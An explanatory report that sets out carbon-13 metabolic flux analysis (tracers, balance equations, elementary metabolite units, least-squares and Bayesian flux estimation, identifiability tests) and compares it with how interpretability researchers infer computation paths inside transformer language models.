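# Inferring internal pathways from tracers: metabolic flux analysis and the computations inside neural networks

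## Fluxes, tracers and the internal steps of a neural network

Metabolic flux analysis is a biochemical method for working out how fast chemical reactions run inside living cells. Researchers feed the cells a nutrient that contains some heavier atoms, measure where those atoms end up, and calculate which reaction rates would have put them there. They use the method to study cancer, design drugs and engineer microbes that make useful chemicals.

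Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A network turns an input into an output through many internal steps, and several chains of steps may lead to the same output. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, researchers often change something inside the network and follow the effects downstream. They do not yet know how often such a change can show which internal computation produced an output, and how often several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

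### What uptake and secretion leave hidden

A cell takes in nutrients such as glucose, converts them step by step with enzymes, and releases what it does not use. The substances along the way are metabolites, and a chain of reactions is a pathway. A flux is the rate at which a reaction or pathway converts material, measured, for instance, in nanomoles per hour. Wang, Wondisford and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic Flux Analysis*, compare the amount of a metabolite to the density of cars on a road and the flux to the flow of traffic. A still photograph shows the density but not the flow. Amount and flux can move in opposite directions. The drug sildenafil blocks the enzyme that breaks down a signalling molecule called cGMP, so cGMP accumulates while the flux through it falls.

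The rates at which cells take up and release substances are easy to measure. For glucose, a researcher measures the amount in the culture medium at two times, counts the cells, and calculates the uptake per cell. *A guide to 13C metabolic flux analysis for the cancer biologist* (Antoniewicz, 2018) gives typical values for growing cancer cells of 100 to 400 nanomoles of glucose taken up, and 200 to 700 nanomoles of lactate released, per million cells per hour. These rates limit what can be happening inside the cell but do not fully determine it, because metabolism often has more than one route from the same starting compound to the same product.

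Glucose is the standard case. Glycolysis splits the six-carbon sugar into two three-carbon pieces. The oxidative pentose phosphate pathway instead removes one carbon as carbon dioxide and can return the rest to glycolysis at a later step. A cell that consumes 100 nanomoles of glucose an hour might send half of it through the pentose phosphate pathway, or a tenth, and the uptake would be the same. The outputs do not readily reveal the split either, because cells also release carbon dioxide through other reactions and use sugar for growth. Citrate is an even harder case. *Methods and Guidelines for Metabolism Studies* lists glucose, glutamine and aspartate as possible sources, with two routes each for glucose and glutamine.

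### How a tracer separates two routes

A tracer is a nutrient with chosen atoms replaced by a heavier isotope, usually carbon-13. Enzymes handle it almost exactly like the ordinary nutrient, but it weighs slightly more, so a mass spectrometer can count the heavy atoms. Each metabolite's labelling pattern is the fractions of its molecules that carry zero, one, two or more labelled atoms, written M+0, M+1, M+2 and so on.

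Each enzyme rearranges carbon atoms in a fixed way, so different routes can leave different patterns. If glucose has heavy atoms at carbons 1 and 2, glycolysis splits it into one half with both heavy atoms (M+2) and one half with none (M+0). The detour removes carbon 1, one of the two heavy atoms, and then reshuffles the rest among several sugars. The pieces that come back are a mixture of M+0, M+1 and M+2, as *Bayesian 13C-Metabolic Flux Analysis of Parallel Tracer Experiments in Granulocytes* describes. In this simple picture, a three-carbon molecule with exactly one heavy atom must have come through the detour.

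*Quantification of lactate from various metabolic pathways* traces the same two routes to lactate, carbon by carbon. Glycolysis gives unlabelled lactate and lactate with heavy atoms at carbons 2 and 3. The detour gives unlabelled lactate, lactate labelled at carbon 3 alone, and lactate labelled at carbons 1 and 3. The two doubly labelled kinds have the same mass as whole molecules, but they can be told apart by the mass of a fragment that has lost carbon 1.

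Calculating how much sugar takes the detour from the labelling pattern is harder. Many researchers estimate it from the ratio of M+1 to M+2. In the experiments on granulocytes, a type of white blood cell, that ratio more than doubled after the cells met bacterial particles to engulf, which suggests that they used the detour more. But some of the sugar that leaves the detour flows back and goes through it again, losing its remaining heavy atom. This turns M+1 into M+0, so the ratio underestimates use of the detour. A full flux analysis instead uses balance equations for the whole reaction network.

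Tracers can also reveal reactions that uptake rates cannot. Glycolysis has a six-carbon intermediate, fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, which should carry two heavy atoms if it comes straight from the tracer just described. Wang and colleagues point out that some of it carries four. Those molecules must have formed when two halves with two heavy atoms each joined, so the reaction that splits the sugar also runs backwards. Tracers can separate routes only if the routes label their products differently. They cannot do so if every carbon in the glucose is heavy, because both halves then look alike whichever route produced them.

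### How a language model computes its next word

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. It first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as having two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text by computing, at each position, a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

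Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The weights are the numbers that training fixed. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes while processing a particular input.

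Every component adds to the same stream, so the final scores are a sum of contributions. In a simplified network, this sum can be split further into paths. Suppose the stream holds a single number, 1. The first layer adds twice what it receives, which makes 3, and the second adds three times what it receives, which makes 12. That 12 is the sum of four terms: 1 (straight through), 2 (first layer only), 3 (second layer only) and 6 (first layer, then second). Each term is the contribution of one computation path, a chain of components through which an input or internal activation affects the output. Ferrando and colleagues do the same expansion with matrices instead of multipliers. Computation paths in a network are analogous to alternative routes in a cell.

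A real transformer does not split so neatly into separate paths, because its nonlinear steps make the effect of one path depend on what arrives by another. For example, if a component gives an output only when two signals are both present, removing either signal removes the whole output, and arithmetic alone cannot determine how much of the output to attribute to each.

Researchers call a subset of components and connections a circuit when they believe it produces a behaviour. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies how small transformers pick up a pattern from examples in their input. To look for circuits, the researchers drew a two-layer transformer as a graph, replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over many inputs, and measured how much the prediction changed. The connections that mattered formed four sparse circuits.

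### Which computation produced the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also have used a direct association between Dallas, "capital" and Austin, learned from similar sentences in its training text. Both routes lead from the same prompt to the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

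The researchers found signs of both routes working in parallel. To test the two-step route, they suppressed the internal activity they had linked to Texas and added activity linked to California, which they had identified with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so the result is good evidence that the model has a middle step that represents something like the state, and that this step can change the answer. It does not show how much of the original "Austin" came through that step and how much through the memorised link. Finding which computation produced an output means finding which paths contributed to it on that occasion and how much each contributed.

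### When only one answer fits

Take two unknown numbers and one measurement:

x + y = 5

Knowing only that x and another number sum to 5 is not enough to find x, since 1 and 4 fit as well as 3 and 2. A quantity is identifiable if, under the assumed model, only one value of it fits ideal data of the stated kind. Here the sum is identifiable but x is not. The split of glucose between two routes has the same form, with a total of 100 instead of 5.

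Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, distinguishes structural from practical non-identifiability. A quantity is structurally non-identifiable when even noise-free data of the given kind would not determine it. For example, measuring x + y = 5 a thousand times does not determine x. Adding a different kind of measurement, x − y = 1, gives x = 3 and y = 2, and a well-chosen tracer does the same for a pair of fluxes. Practical non-identifiability results from noise and limited data. Suppose the second measurement is instead x + 1.01y = 5.02. In principle this also gives x = 3 and y = 2, but a reading of 5.03 would give x = 2 and y = 3, so an error of 0.01 changes each value by 1. Better instruments or more repetitions can fix this problem.

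The answer depends on the assumed model as much as on the data. Suppose the model omits a third route, z, and the true values are x = 2, y = 1 and z = 2. The measurements are still 5 and 1, so an analyst using the two-route model still gets a unique solution, with x = 3, even though the true value of x is 2.

### Hidden rates and missing units

Biochemists worked out the main reactions of cell metabolism during the twentieth century, and for the central pathways they also know which carbon atom goes where, but they cannot see the rates. They know less about reactions outside these pathways. In *The topology of metabolic isotope labeling networks*, Weitzel, Wiechert and Nöh (2007) gave limited knowledge of atom movements as one reason why flux analysis kept mainly to central metabolism.

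In a neural network the situation is nearly the reverse. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation, rerun the same input, and change any number. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that biology offers no comparable access. But the weights do not come with a list of meaningful parts. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse.

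Part of the trouble is an identifiability problem. When one matrix directly follows another, we can rotate the vector between them and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing any output. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which set of axes to use, just as x + y = 5 doesn't determine x. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the nonlinear function inside an MLP block breaks this symmetry and makes the individual neurons a preferred set of axes. However, this doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning.

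Researchers have proposed many other units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions in the space of activations, entries in a dictionary of directions learned by a second network, and nodes in a circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights into components that sum to the full set. On any one input, the causally important components are enough to compute the output. The choice of unit can change the finding. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that networks that show no division of labour between individual neurons often show a clear one between subspaces, which are sets of directions that each involve many neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) calls an analysis "doomed" if it assumes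 the wrong units.

The Dallas example depends on such a choice. In it, "Texas" was a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues put together by hand from the 30 million supplied by a separate network they had trained. They caution that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". The identity of a carbon atom is clear, because it is the same atom at the start and end of a pathway.

Some interpretability research already uses related ideas. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) borrows the concept of identifiability from statistics and reports that, in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) treats a transformer's responses to interventions as an inverse problem, reasoning from measured effects back to the mechanism. Neither paper draws on metabolic flux analysis, and a search found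 no published interpretability work that does, so the comparison between tracers in cells and interventions in networks is original to this report.

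## How fluxes determine labelling patterns

Researchers measure labels to infer fluxes, but it is easier to assume a rate for every reaction and calculate the labelling pattern those rates would produce. Young, Walther and colleagues (2007), in *An Elementary Metabolite Unit (EMU) Based Method of Isotopically Nonstationary Flux Analysis*, call this the forward problem. The inverse problem is to find the fluxes that reproduce the measured labels, and software solves it by repeating the forward calculation with better and better guesses.

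The forward calculation needs a list of reactions, a record of where each carbon atom goes in each reaction, and the labelling of the nutrient.

### Balancing the material

At metabolic steady state, the fluxes and the amounts of metabolites inside the cell stay constant. Each metabolite must therefore form as fast as it disappears, which gives one equation per metabolite.

Suppose a cell takes up a substance A at a measured rate of 100. A can turn into B directly (flux v1), or it can turn into C (v2), which then turns into B (v3). B leaves the cell (v4). The balances are

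A: v1 + v2 = 100

C: v2 − v3 = 0

B: v1 + v3 − v4 = 0

The usual shorthand for such a set is S·v = b. Here v is the list of unknown fluxes and b holds the right-hand sides, including any measured rates. S, the stoichiometric matrix, holds the coefficients:

| Balance | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

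The rank of S is the number of rows that are independent, meaning that they do not follow from the others. Nöh, Niedenführ and colleagues (2018), in *A Pareto approach to resolve the conflict between information gain and experimental costs*, give the rule for counting what remains unknown:

number of free fluxes = number of fluxes − rank of S

In this example that is 4 − 3 = 1. If we choose v2 as the free flux, then v1 = 100 − v2, v3 = v2 and v4 = 100. Any v2 between 0 and 100 satisfies the balances. Moving 10 units from the direct route to the detour lowers v1 by 10, raises v2 and v3 by 10, and changes nothing else.

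Measuring how fast B leaves the cell adds a fourth equation, v4 = 100, but this already follows from the other three, so the rank stays at 3 and the fluxes remain undetermined.

Growing cells divert some intermediates into building material, which affects some parts of the network more than others. Antoniewicz's guide for cancer biologists puts the drain on the early intermediates of glucose metabolism at about 2 to 3 nanomoles per million cells per hour, about a hundredth of typical glucose uptake and small enough to ignore. The drain on acetyl-CoA, which cells use to make fat, is about 28 in the same units. This is similar to other fluxes in that region, so the model has to include it.

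Reversible reactions also leave fluxes undetermined. A reaction that runs forward at 150 and backward at 50 has the same net effect as one that runs only forward at 100. The back-and-forth part is called the exchange flux, and it cancels out of every mass balance.

The middle of glycolysis has two such reactions. One is the splitting of fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, which can also run backwards and rejoin the two halves. The other turns those halves, dihydroxyacetone phosphate (DHAP) and glyceraldehyde 3-phosphate (GAP), into each other. Only GAP continues down the pathway. If glucose comes in at 100 and this is the only route, Wang and colleagues find that three balances constrain five unknown fluxes:

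splitting = 100 + rejoining

DHAP to GAP = 100 + GAP to DHAP

GAP leaving = 200

The rejoining flux and the flux from GAP to DHAP are both free. Realistic models have many more free fluxes. The larger of two models of the bacterium *E. coli* that Young and colleagues studied has 35.

### Where each carbon goes

An atom map records where each carbon atom goes in a reaction. One common notation gives each carbon a letter. In outline, the first stage of the oxidative pentose phosphate pathway is

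abcdef → bcdef + a

where the single a is carbon dioxide. When fructose 1,6-bisphosphate splits, abc becomes DHAP and def becomes GAP.

The map must account for molecular symmetry. Succinate, a four-carbon molecule in the citric acid cycle, is the same from either end, so enzymes act on both ends equally. The map therefore has to send half of the molecules onward as abcd and half as dcba. Citrate, in the same cycle, has two arms with the same structure, but the enzyme that processes it always acts on the same arm. Antoniewicz (2006), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Metabolic Pathways Through the Combined Use of Multiple Isotopic Tracers*, warns that models had often left out such details. A map that treated citrate like succinate would scramble the label and give wrong predictions even if every flux were right.

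An atom map lets one follow each labelled version of a molecule separately. These versions, called isotopomers, differ only in which positions hold a heavy atom. Each carbon is either heavy or not, so a molecule with n carbons has 2ⁿ isotopomers, or 8 for a three-carbon molecule and 64 for glucose. A basic mass measurement only counts heavy atoms, so if a three-carbon molecule has one heavy carbon, all three possible isotopomers appear as M+1.

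### One metabolite fed by two routes

Some time after the tracer arrives, the labelling patterns stop changing. At this isotopic steady state, each isotopomer must also form as fast as it disappears.

In the small network above, B forms at rate v1 from A and at rate v3 from C. Take one isotopomer of B. Suppose it makes up a fraction p of what the direct route delivers, a fraction q of what the detour delivers, and a fraction m of all the B in the cell. Its balance is

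v1·p + v3·q = (v1 + v3)·m

If f is the share of B that comes by the detour, v3/(v1 + v3), this becomes

m = (1 − f)·p + f·q

The labelling of B is an average of what the two routes deliver, weighted by their fluxes. Solving for f gives

f = (m − p)/(q − p)

Mass balance constrains only the sum v1 + v3. The isotopomer balance multiplies the two fluxes by different numbers, p and q, so it is an independent equation, just as x − y = 1 is independent of x + y = 5.

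*OpenMebius* (Kajihata, Furusawa and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with glucose labelled only at carbon 1 and the amino acid alanine, which cells make from the end product of glycolysis. Glycolysis turns each glucose into one labelled and one unlabelled alanine, so p = 0.5. The pentose phosphate route removes carbon 1, so q = 0. If 40% of the alanine is labelled, then f = (0.4 − 0.5)/(0 − 0.5) = 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the alanine came through the pentose phosphate route.

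*An analytic and systematic framework for estimating metabolic flux ratios from 13C tracer experiments* (Rantanen, Rousu and colleagues, 2008) uses balances of this kind to estimate flux ratios in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, including the share of its oxaloacetate, a four-carbon molecule, that came round the citric acid cycle rather than from pyruvate. The estimated share was 42% with uniformly labelled glucose and 37% with glucose labelled only at carbon 1. The two tracers leave quite different labelling patterns, so the rough agreement is some evidence that the method measures a property of the cell.

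When p = q, the formula for f divides by zero. The isotopomer balance is then just the mass balance multiplied by p, so it adds no information. This happens when cells are fed glucose in which every carbon is heavy, but it can also happen in less obvious ways. Rantanen and colleagues also analysed the effect of feeding *B. subtilis* fully labelled malate, a four-carbon acid. In their model, the pentose phosphate pathway still rearranged carbon, but none of the rearranged pieces could flow back to pyruvate or two metabolites upstream of it. All routes into those three metabolites delivered the same pattern, so each route's share was impossible to calculate. Preliminary measurements agreed with this analysis.

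The balance does not include the rates at which the cell uses up B, because consumption removes every isotopomer in proportion to its abundance. It also omits the amount of B in the cell, although that amount matters in experiments that sample cells before the labels settle. Doubling both v1 and v3 leaves m unchanged, so labels give only the ratio between routes. To convert ratios into nanomoles per hour, researchers need at least one measured rate, usually glucose uptake.

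### From one balance to a whole network

So far p and q have been known numbers. In a real network, they depend on the labelling of other metabolites, which depends on still others, sometimes in a loop. All the balances have to hold at once. Nöh and colleagues write the result as

x = x(v_free, x_inp)

The free fluxes and the labelling of the nutrient together determine x, the full labelling state of the cell.

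An *E. coli* model in Weitzel and colleagues has 10,390 isotopomers, each with its own balance equation. Solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, and fitting fluxes to data requires solving the whole set hundreds of times.

The equations are also nonlinear, because they multiply one unknown labelled fraction by another wherever two molecules join. For example, if 70% of one partner and 50% of the other are labelled, 35% of the joined molecules carry both labels.

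Antoniewicz's 2006 thesis develops elementary metabolite units (EMUs), which deal with both problems. An EMU is any chosen group of atoms within a metabolite, such as the first three carbons of fructose 1,6-bisphosphate. The method works backwards from what the instrument will measure, listing only the groups of atoms that can affect the measurement.

Wang and colleagues apply this to the middle of glycolysis. To predict the labelling of whole fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, which has six carbons, we start with its sources. It forms either from glucose, with all six carbons kept together, or when DHAP and GAP rejoin, so the calculation also needs whole DHAP and whole GAP, which have three carbons each. DHAP comes from the first half of fructose 1,6-bisphosphate or from GAP, and GAP comes from the second half or from DHAP. The first half comes from the first half of glucose or from DHAP, and the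 second half comes from the second half of glucose or from GAP. Every source is now either glucose, whose labelling is known, or a group already included, so no more groups are needed. The calculation uses three groups of atoms from fructose 1,6-bisphosphate (the first half, the second half and the whole) instead of 64 isotopomers.

The smaller groups come first. Suppose the tracer is glucose with heavy atoms at carbons 1 and 2, the rejoining flux is 50, and the flux from GAP to DHAP is 150. By the mass balances above, splitting then runs at 150 and DHAP turns into GAP at 250. Let d and g be the M+2 fractions of DHAP and GAP, and let h1 and h2 be those of the first and second halves of fructose 1,6-bisphosphate. In each balance, the total flux into a group stands on the left and its sources on the right:

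300·d = 150·h1 + 150·g

400·g = 150·h2 + 250·d

150·h1 = 100·1 + 50·d

150·h2 = 100·0 + 50·g

The 1 and the 0 describe the tracer, in which the first half of the glucose always has two heavy atoms and the second half has none. The solution is d = 0.70, g = 0.50, h1 = 0.90 and h2 = 0.167.

When DHAP and GAP rejoin to form the six-carbon fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% of the product is M+4, 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% is M+0, and the other 50% is M+2. A third of all fructose 1,6-bisphosphate forms this way (50 out of 150), and the rest comes straight from glucose and is M+2. The predicted labelling is therefore 5% M+0, 83.3% M+2 and 11.7% M+4. The two exchange fluxes measurably affect this pattern, even though they cancel out of every mass balance.

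Multiplying d by g did not make the problem nonlinear, because both were already known. This works in general because an EMU's labelling depends only on EMUs of the same size or smaller. Software can therefore solve one set of linear equations for each size, from smallest to largest. Antoniewicz argues in his thesis that each set has exactly one solution as long as the fluxes are not zero.

The whole molecule must be tracked as well as its two halves, because the halves are not independent. In fructose 1,6-bisphosphate that comes straight from glucose, a labelled first half always sits next to an unlabelled second half. Multiplying h1 by h2 therefore predicts 15% M+4, when the correct figure is 11.7%.

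The savings grow with the size of the problem:

| Model | Variables without EMUs | EMUs |
|---|---|---|
| Six-metabolite teaching network in Antoniewicz's thesis | 36 | 14 |
| Large *E. coli* network in Young and colleagues | 4,612 | 318 |
| Glucose synthesis with heavy carbon, hydrogen and oxygen | more than 2 million | 354 |

The last row comes from *Elementary metabolite units (EMU)* (2006), which presented the method. Its predictions are identical to those of the full isotopomer calculation, because the method drops only atom groups that cannot affect the chosen measurement. The list of groups it keeps therefore depends on the measurement.

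*EMUlator* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) further reduces a simple model of the citric acid cycle from 24 EMU variables to 9. It merges steps that have only one source, since these pass the label on unchanged, and groups of atoms that are equivalent by symmetry. By 2019, every major software package for carbon-13 flux analysis was built on EMUs, according to *Tandem Mass Spectrometry for 13C Metabolic Flux Analysis* (Choi and Antoniewicz, 2019).

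### Glycolysis and the pentose phosphate detour

The same reasoning quantifies how much glucose goes through glycolysis and how much through the oxidative pentose phosphate pathway. The tracer is again glucose with heavy atoms at carbons 1 and 2, and the measured metabolite is 3-phosphoglycerate, a three-carbon molecule that glycolysis makes soon after the sugar splits.

By glycolysis alone, the pattern is 50% M+0 and 50% M+2.

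When three molecules of glucose take the detour, each loses carbon 1, which is heavy, as carbon dioxide. That leaves three five-carbon sugars, each with one heavy atom. The pathway then reshuffles these 15 carbons into two six-carbon sugars and one three-carbon piece. One six-carbon sugar has heavy atoms at carbons 1 and 3, the other has one at carbon 1, and the three-carbon piece has none. Glycolysis splits the two six-carbon sugars, which brings the total to five three-carbon pieces: three M+0, one M+1 and one M+2. Antoniewicz's guide gives the same pattern for a single pass, as 60% M+0, 20% M+1 and 20% M+2.

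Now let f be the share of 3-phosphoglycerate that comes by the detour. Averaging the two patterns gives

M+0 = 0.5·(1 − f) + 0.6·f = 0.5 + 0.1·f

M+1 = 0.2·f

M+2 = 0.5·(1 − f) + 0.2·f = 0.5 − 0.3·f

If f = 0.3, the predicted labelling is 53% M+0, 6% M+1 and 41% M+2. M+1 would reach only 20% if all the 3-phosphoglycerate came by the detour (f = 1), so an error of one percentage point in M+1 shifts the estimate of f by 0.05.

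The formulas can also be used to check this simple model. A measurement of 6% M+1 implies f = 0.3, and 38% M+2 implies f = 0.4. If the same sample gave both measurements and measurement error could not explain the gap, no value of f would fit, and some part of the model would have to be wrong.

It is easy to misread f as the share of glucose that takes the detour. It is the share of the product, and the two differ because the detour loses carbon. Three molecules of glucose give six of 3-phosphoglycerate by glycolysis but only five by the detour. If a share u of the glucose takes the detour, then

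f = 5u/(6 − u)

and f = 0.3 corresponds to u = 0.34. The gap is small here, but a study that reports "30% through the pentose phosphate pathway" could mean either.

Recycling through the detour is a bigger problem because it changes the 60%, 20% and 20% proportions. A reversible reaction can turn the detour's six-carbon product, fructose 6-phosphate, back into glucose 6-phosphate, the detour's starting point. After repeated passes, M+1 and M+2 can each fall well below 20% for material that came by the detour. How far they fall depends partly on the exchange flux between the two sugars, which the mass balances do not determine. A full model therefore calculates the detour's pattern from the assumed fluxes, including that exchange flux.

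## Recovering fluxes from labels, and when the answer is unique

To recover fluxes from measured labels, software adjusts the free fluxes until the predicted labels match. Other sets of fluxes may match equally well.

### Fitting by least squares

The usual measure of the mismatch is the sum of squared residuals, or SSR:

SSR = sum over all measurements of ((measured − predicted) / standard error)²

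Dividing each difference between measured and predicted values by the measurement's standard error gives precise measurements more influence on the fit. Antoniewicz lists typical errors of 0.004 for labelled fractions measured by mass spectrometry after gas chromatography, 0.01 after liquid chromatography, and 5 to 10% for uptake and secretion rates.

In the example of glycolysis and the pentose phosphate detour, glucose with heavy atoms at carbons 1 and 2 gives M+1 = 0.2·f and M+2 = 0.5 − 0.3·f, where f is the share of 3-phosphoglycerate that comes by the detour. Suppose the measurements are 6.4% M+1 and 40.7% M+2. The first alone implies f = 0.32 and the second alone implies f = 0.31. The value with the lowest SSR lies between them:

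f = (0.2 × 0.064 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.407)) / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.313

It is closer to 0.31 because M+2 changes more than M+1 when f changes. M+0 adds no information, since the three fractions always sum to 1.

One formula is enough here because the predictions are straight lines in f. In a full network they are curves, and the SSR can have several low points. Suppose a cell makes a molecule by joining two copies of the same piece, and a fraction a of the pieces carries one heavy atom. The fraction of the product with exactly one heavy atom is 2a(1 − a). If that fraction is 42%, a = 0.3 and a = 0.7 both fit perfectly, and a search that only moves downhill will find whichever is nearer its starting point. A search can also get stuck at a low point that isn't the best fit.

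Antoniewicz therefore recommends starting the fit at least ten times from random fluxes and keeping the result with the lowest SSR. If several starts reach the same lowest SSR, it is more likely to be the true minimum. Comparing the fluxes from those starts is also useful, because if different fluxes give the same SSR, the data have more than one explanation.

Yang, Frick and Heinzle (2008), in *Hybrid optimization for 13C metabolic flux analysis using systems parametrized by compactification*, tested flux recovery on a model of *B. subtilis*. They chose a set of fluxes, calculated the resulting labelling, and then tried to recover the fluxes from that labelling, starting from 200 random points. Their method, which follows the slope of the SSR, reached an almost perfect fit every time and took about five minutes on average. Two methods that search more randomly had not found an acceptable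 fit after five to seven hours. Part of the speed came from replacing each free flux v with v/(α + v), where α is a constant, which maps the range from zero to infinity onto the range from 0 to 1. Without this substitution, a fit took 27 minutes on average and often failed.

Researchers are still working to speed up the forward calculation. *13CFLUX* (Stratmann, Beyß and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that performs it in C++ and lets users control it from Python.

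### Testing the fit

The best fit may still be a bad one. If the model is right and the measurement errors are random and of the assumed size, the lowest SSR follows a chi-square distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements and p is the number of quantities fitted. On average it equals n − p. With two measurements and one unknown, n − p = 1, and 95% of SSRs fall between 0.001 and 5.02. The fit above passes because its SSR of 0.17 is within this range. The *B. subtilis* model has 193 measurements and 19 unknowns, and Yang and colleagues put the upper limit for its SSR at 206.

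The conflicting measurements from earlier, 6% M+1 and 38% M+2, fit best at f = 0.37. With an assumed measurement error of 0.004, the SSR is 17.3 and the fit fails. With an error of 0.01, which is typical of liquid chromatography, the SSR is 2.8 and the fit passes. Antoniewicz lists wrongly assumed errors as a common reason for failing the test, along with contaminated measurements and mistakes or gaps in the network model. An SSR below the lower limit suggests that the assumed errors are too large.

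### How precise the estimate is

The precision of f depends on how much the predictions change when f changes. The derivatives are 0.2 for M+1 and −0.3 for M+2. If each measurement has an independent error of 0.004, then

standard error of f = 0.004 / √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.011

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.33. M+1 alone would give a standard error of 0.020. The errors may not be independent, since a fraction that is too high pushes the others down. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, the standard error rises to 0.013. Converting f into nanomoles per hour adds the 5 to 10% error of the uptake rate.

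This formula works when the predictions change in proportion to the flux. For exchange fluxes they often do not. Take the middle of glycolysis again, with the same tracer, glucose coming in at 100, and an exchange flux w between DHAP and GAP. If the two halves of the sugar never rejoin, the M+2 fraction of DHAP is

d = 0.5 + 50/(100 + w)

An error of 0.004 in d then has very different effects on the estimate of w:

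| True w | d | Estimate if d reads 0.004 too high | Estimate if d reads 0.004 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.750 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 0.545 | 911 | 1,106 |
| 10,000 | 0.505 | 5,500 | 52,500 |

When exchange is fast, the label is already almost evenly mixed, so even faster exchange hardly changes the labeling. The same instrument and tracer can therefore determine a flux well in one cell and badly in another. *Investigation of useful carbon tracers for 13C-metabolic flux analysis of Escherichia coli* lists the fluxes themselves among the factors that determine precision.

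In such cases researchers can instead fix one flux at a series of values and refit the others each time. The values that keep the SSR within 3.84 of its minimum form a 95% interval. Researchers can also repeatedly add random noise to the data and refit to see how much the fluxes vary. *GC/MS-based 13C metabolic flux analysis resolves the parallel and cyclic photomixotrophic metabolism* used 100 simulated results for each planned experiment on *Synechocystis*, a bacterium that can live on light and sugar together. Glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 2, the tracer in the example above, did not even determine the direction of the flux through the main glycolytic route.

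### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution over all possible sets of fluxes instead of a single best set with an interval around each flux. It uses Bayes' rule:

p(v | y) = p(y | v) · p(v) / p(y)

Here v is a set of fluxes and y is the data. The prior, p(v), describes what the researcher assumed about the fluxes before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(y | v), is the probability of the data given those fluxes. The result, p(v | y), is the posterior. The last term, p(y), is the same for every set of fluxes and only scales the result.

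Real networks have too many free fluxes to calculate the posterior at every point, so *BayFlux* (Backman, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) draws samples from it. The program starts from fluxes that satisfy the mass balances, proposes a jump to another such set, and calculates the labelling there. It always accepts a jump to a better fit, and accepts a jump to a worse one with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. In the example with f, a jump from the best value to one standard error away raises the SSR by 1, so the program accepts it with probability e^(−1/2), or 61%. If it rejects a jump, it counts the current fluxes as a sample again. After millions of jumps, the share of samples in any region approximates that region's posterior probability.

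Backman and colleagues compared ten million samples with an ordinary least-squares fit for an *E. coli* model with 66 reactions. The least-squares fluxes always fell within the sampled distributions, so the two methods agreed for this model. But the probability was rarely spread evenly over the confidence interval, and the interval's endpoints alone don't show how it was distributed.

The methods differ more when separate regions fit equally well. In the example with two joined pieces, the posterior has one peak at a = 0.3 and another at a = 0.7. A least-squares fit gives one of these values and may miss the other. The posterior mean, a = 0.5, is no better as a summary because it predicts 50% M+1, and the measurement was 42%.

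A posterior can also look informative when the data are not. If the labels do not depend on f, the posterior is the same as the prior. With a prior that treats all values of f from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior mean is then 0.5 whatever the true value of f. We can detect this only by comparing the posterior with the prior.

### The rank test

With fully labelled glucose, the model predicts 100% M+3 for 3-phosphoglycerate whatever the value of f. The fit is excellent and passes the chi-square test, but it is equally good at f = 0 and f = 1. The derivatives of the prediction with respect to f are zero, so the formula for the standard error divides by zero, and a more precise instrument would not help.

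The same idea gives a test for whole networks. We write the derivatives in a table called the Jacobian matrix, with a row for each measurement and a column for each free flux. Each entry is the change in one predicted measurement per small change in one flux. The fluxes pass the test if the matrix has full column rank, which means that no column is a combination of the others. Every small change in the free fluxes then changes at least one prediction. Suppose instead that there are three free fluxes and the first two columns are identical:

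| | Flux 1 | Flux 2 | Flux 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Measurement B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Measurement C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Raising flux 1 by one unit and lowering flux 2 by one unit, written as (1, −1, 0), changes none of the measurements. The null space is the set of all changes that leave the measurements the same. Fluxes 1 and 2 are not identifiable, but flux 3 is, because its entry is zero in every change in the null space. Yang and colleagues used the null space to find the identifiable fluxes because earlier tests based on the rank alone did not separate them from the others.

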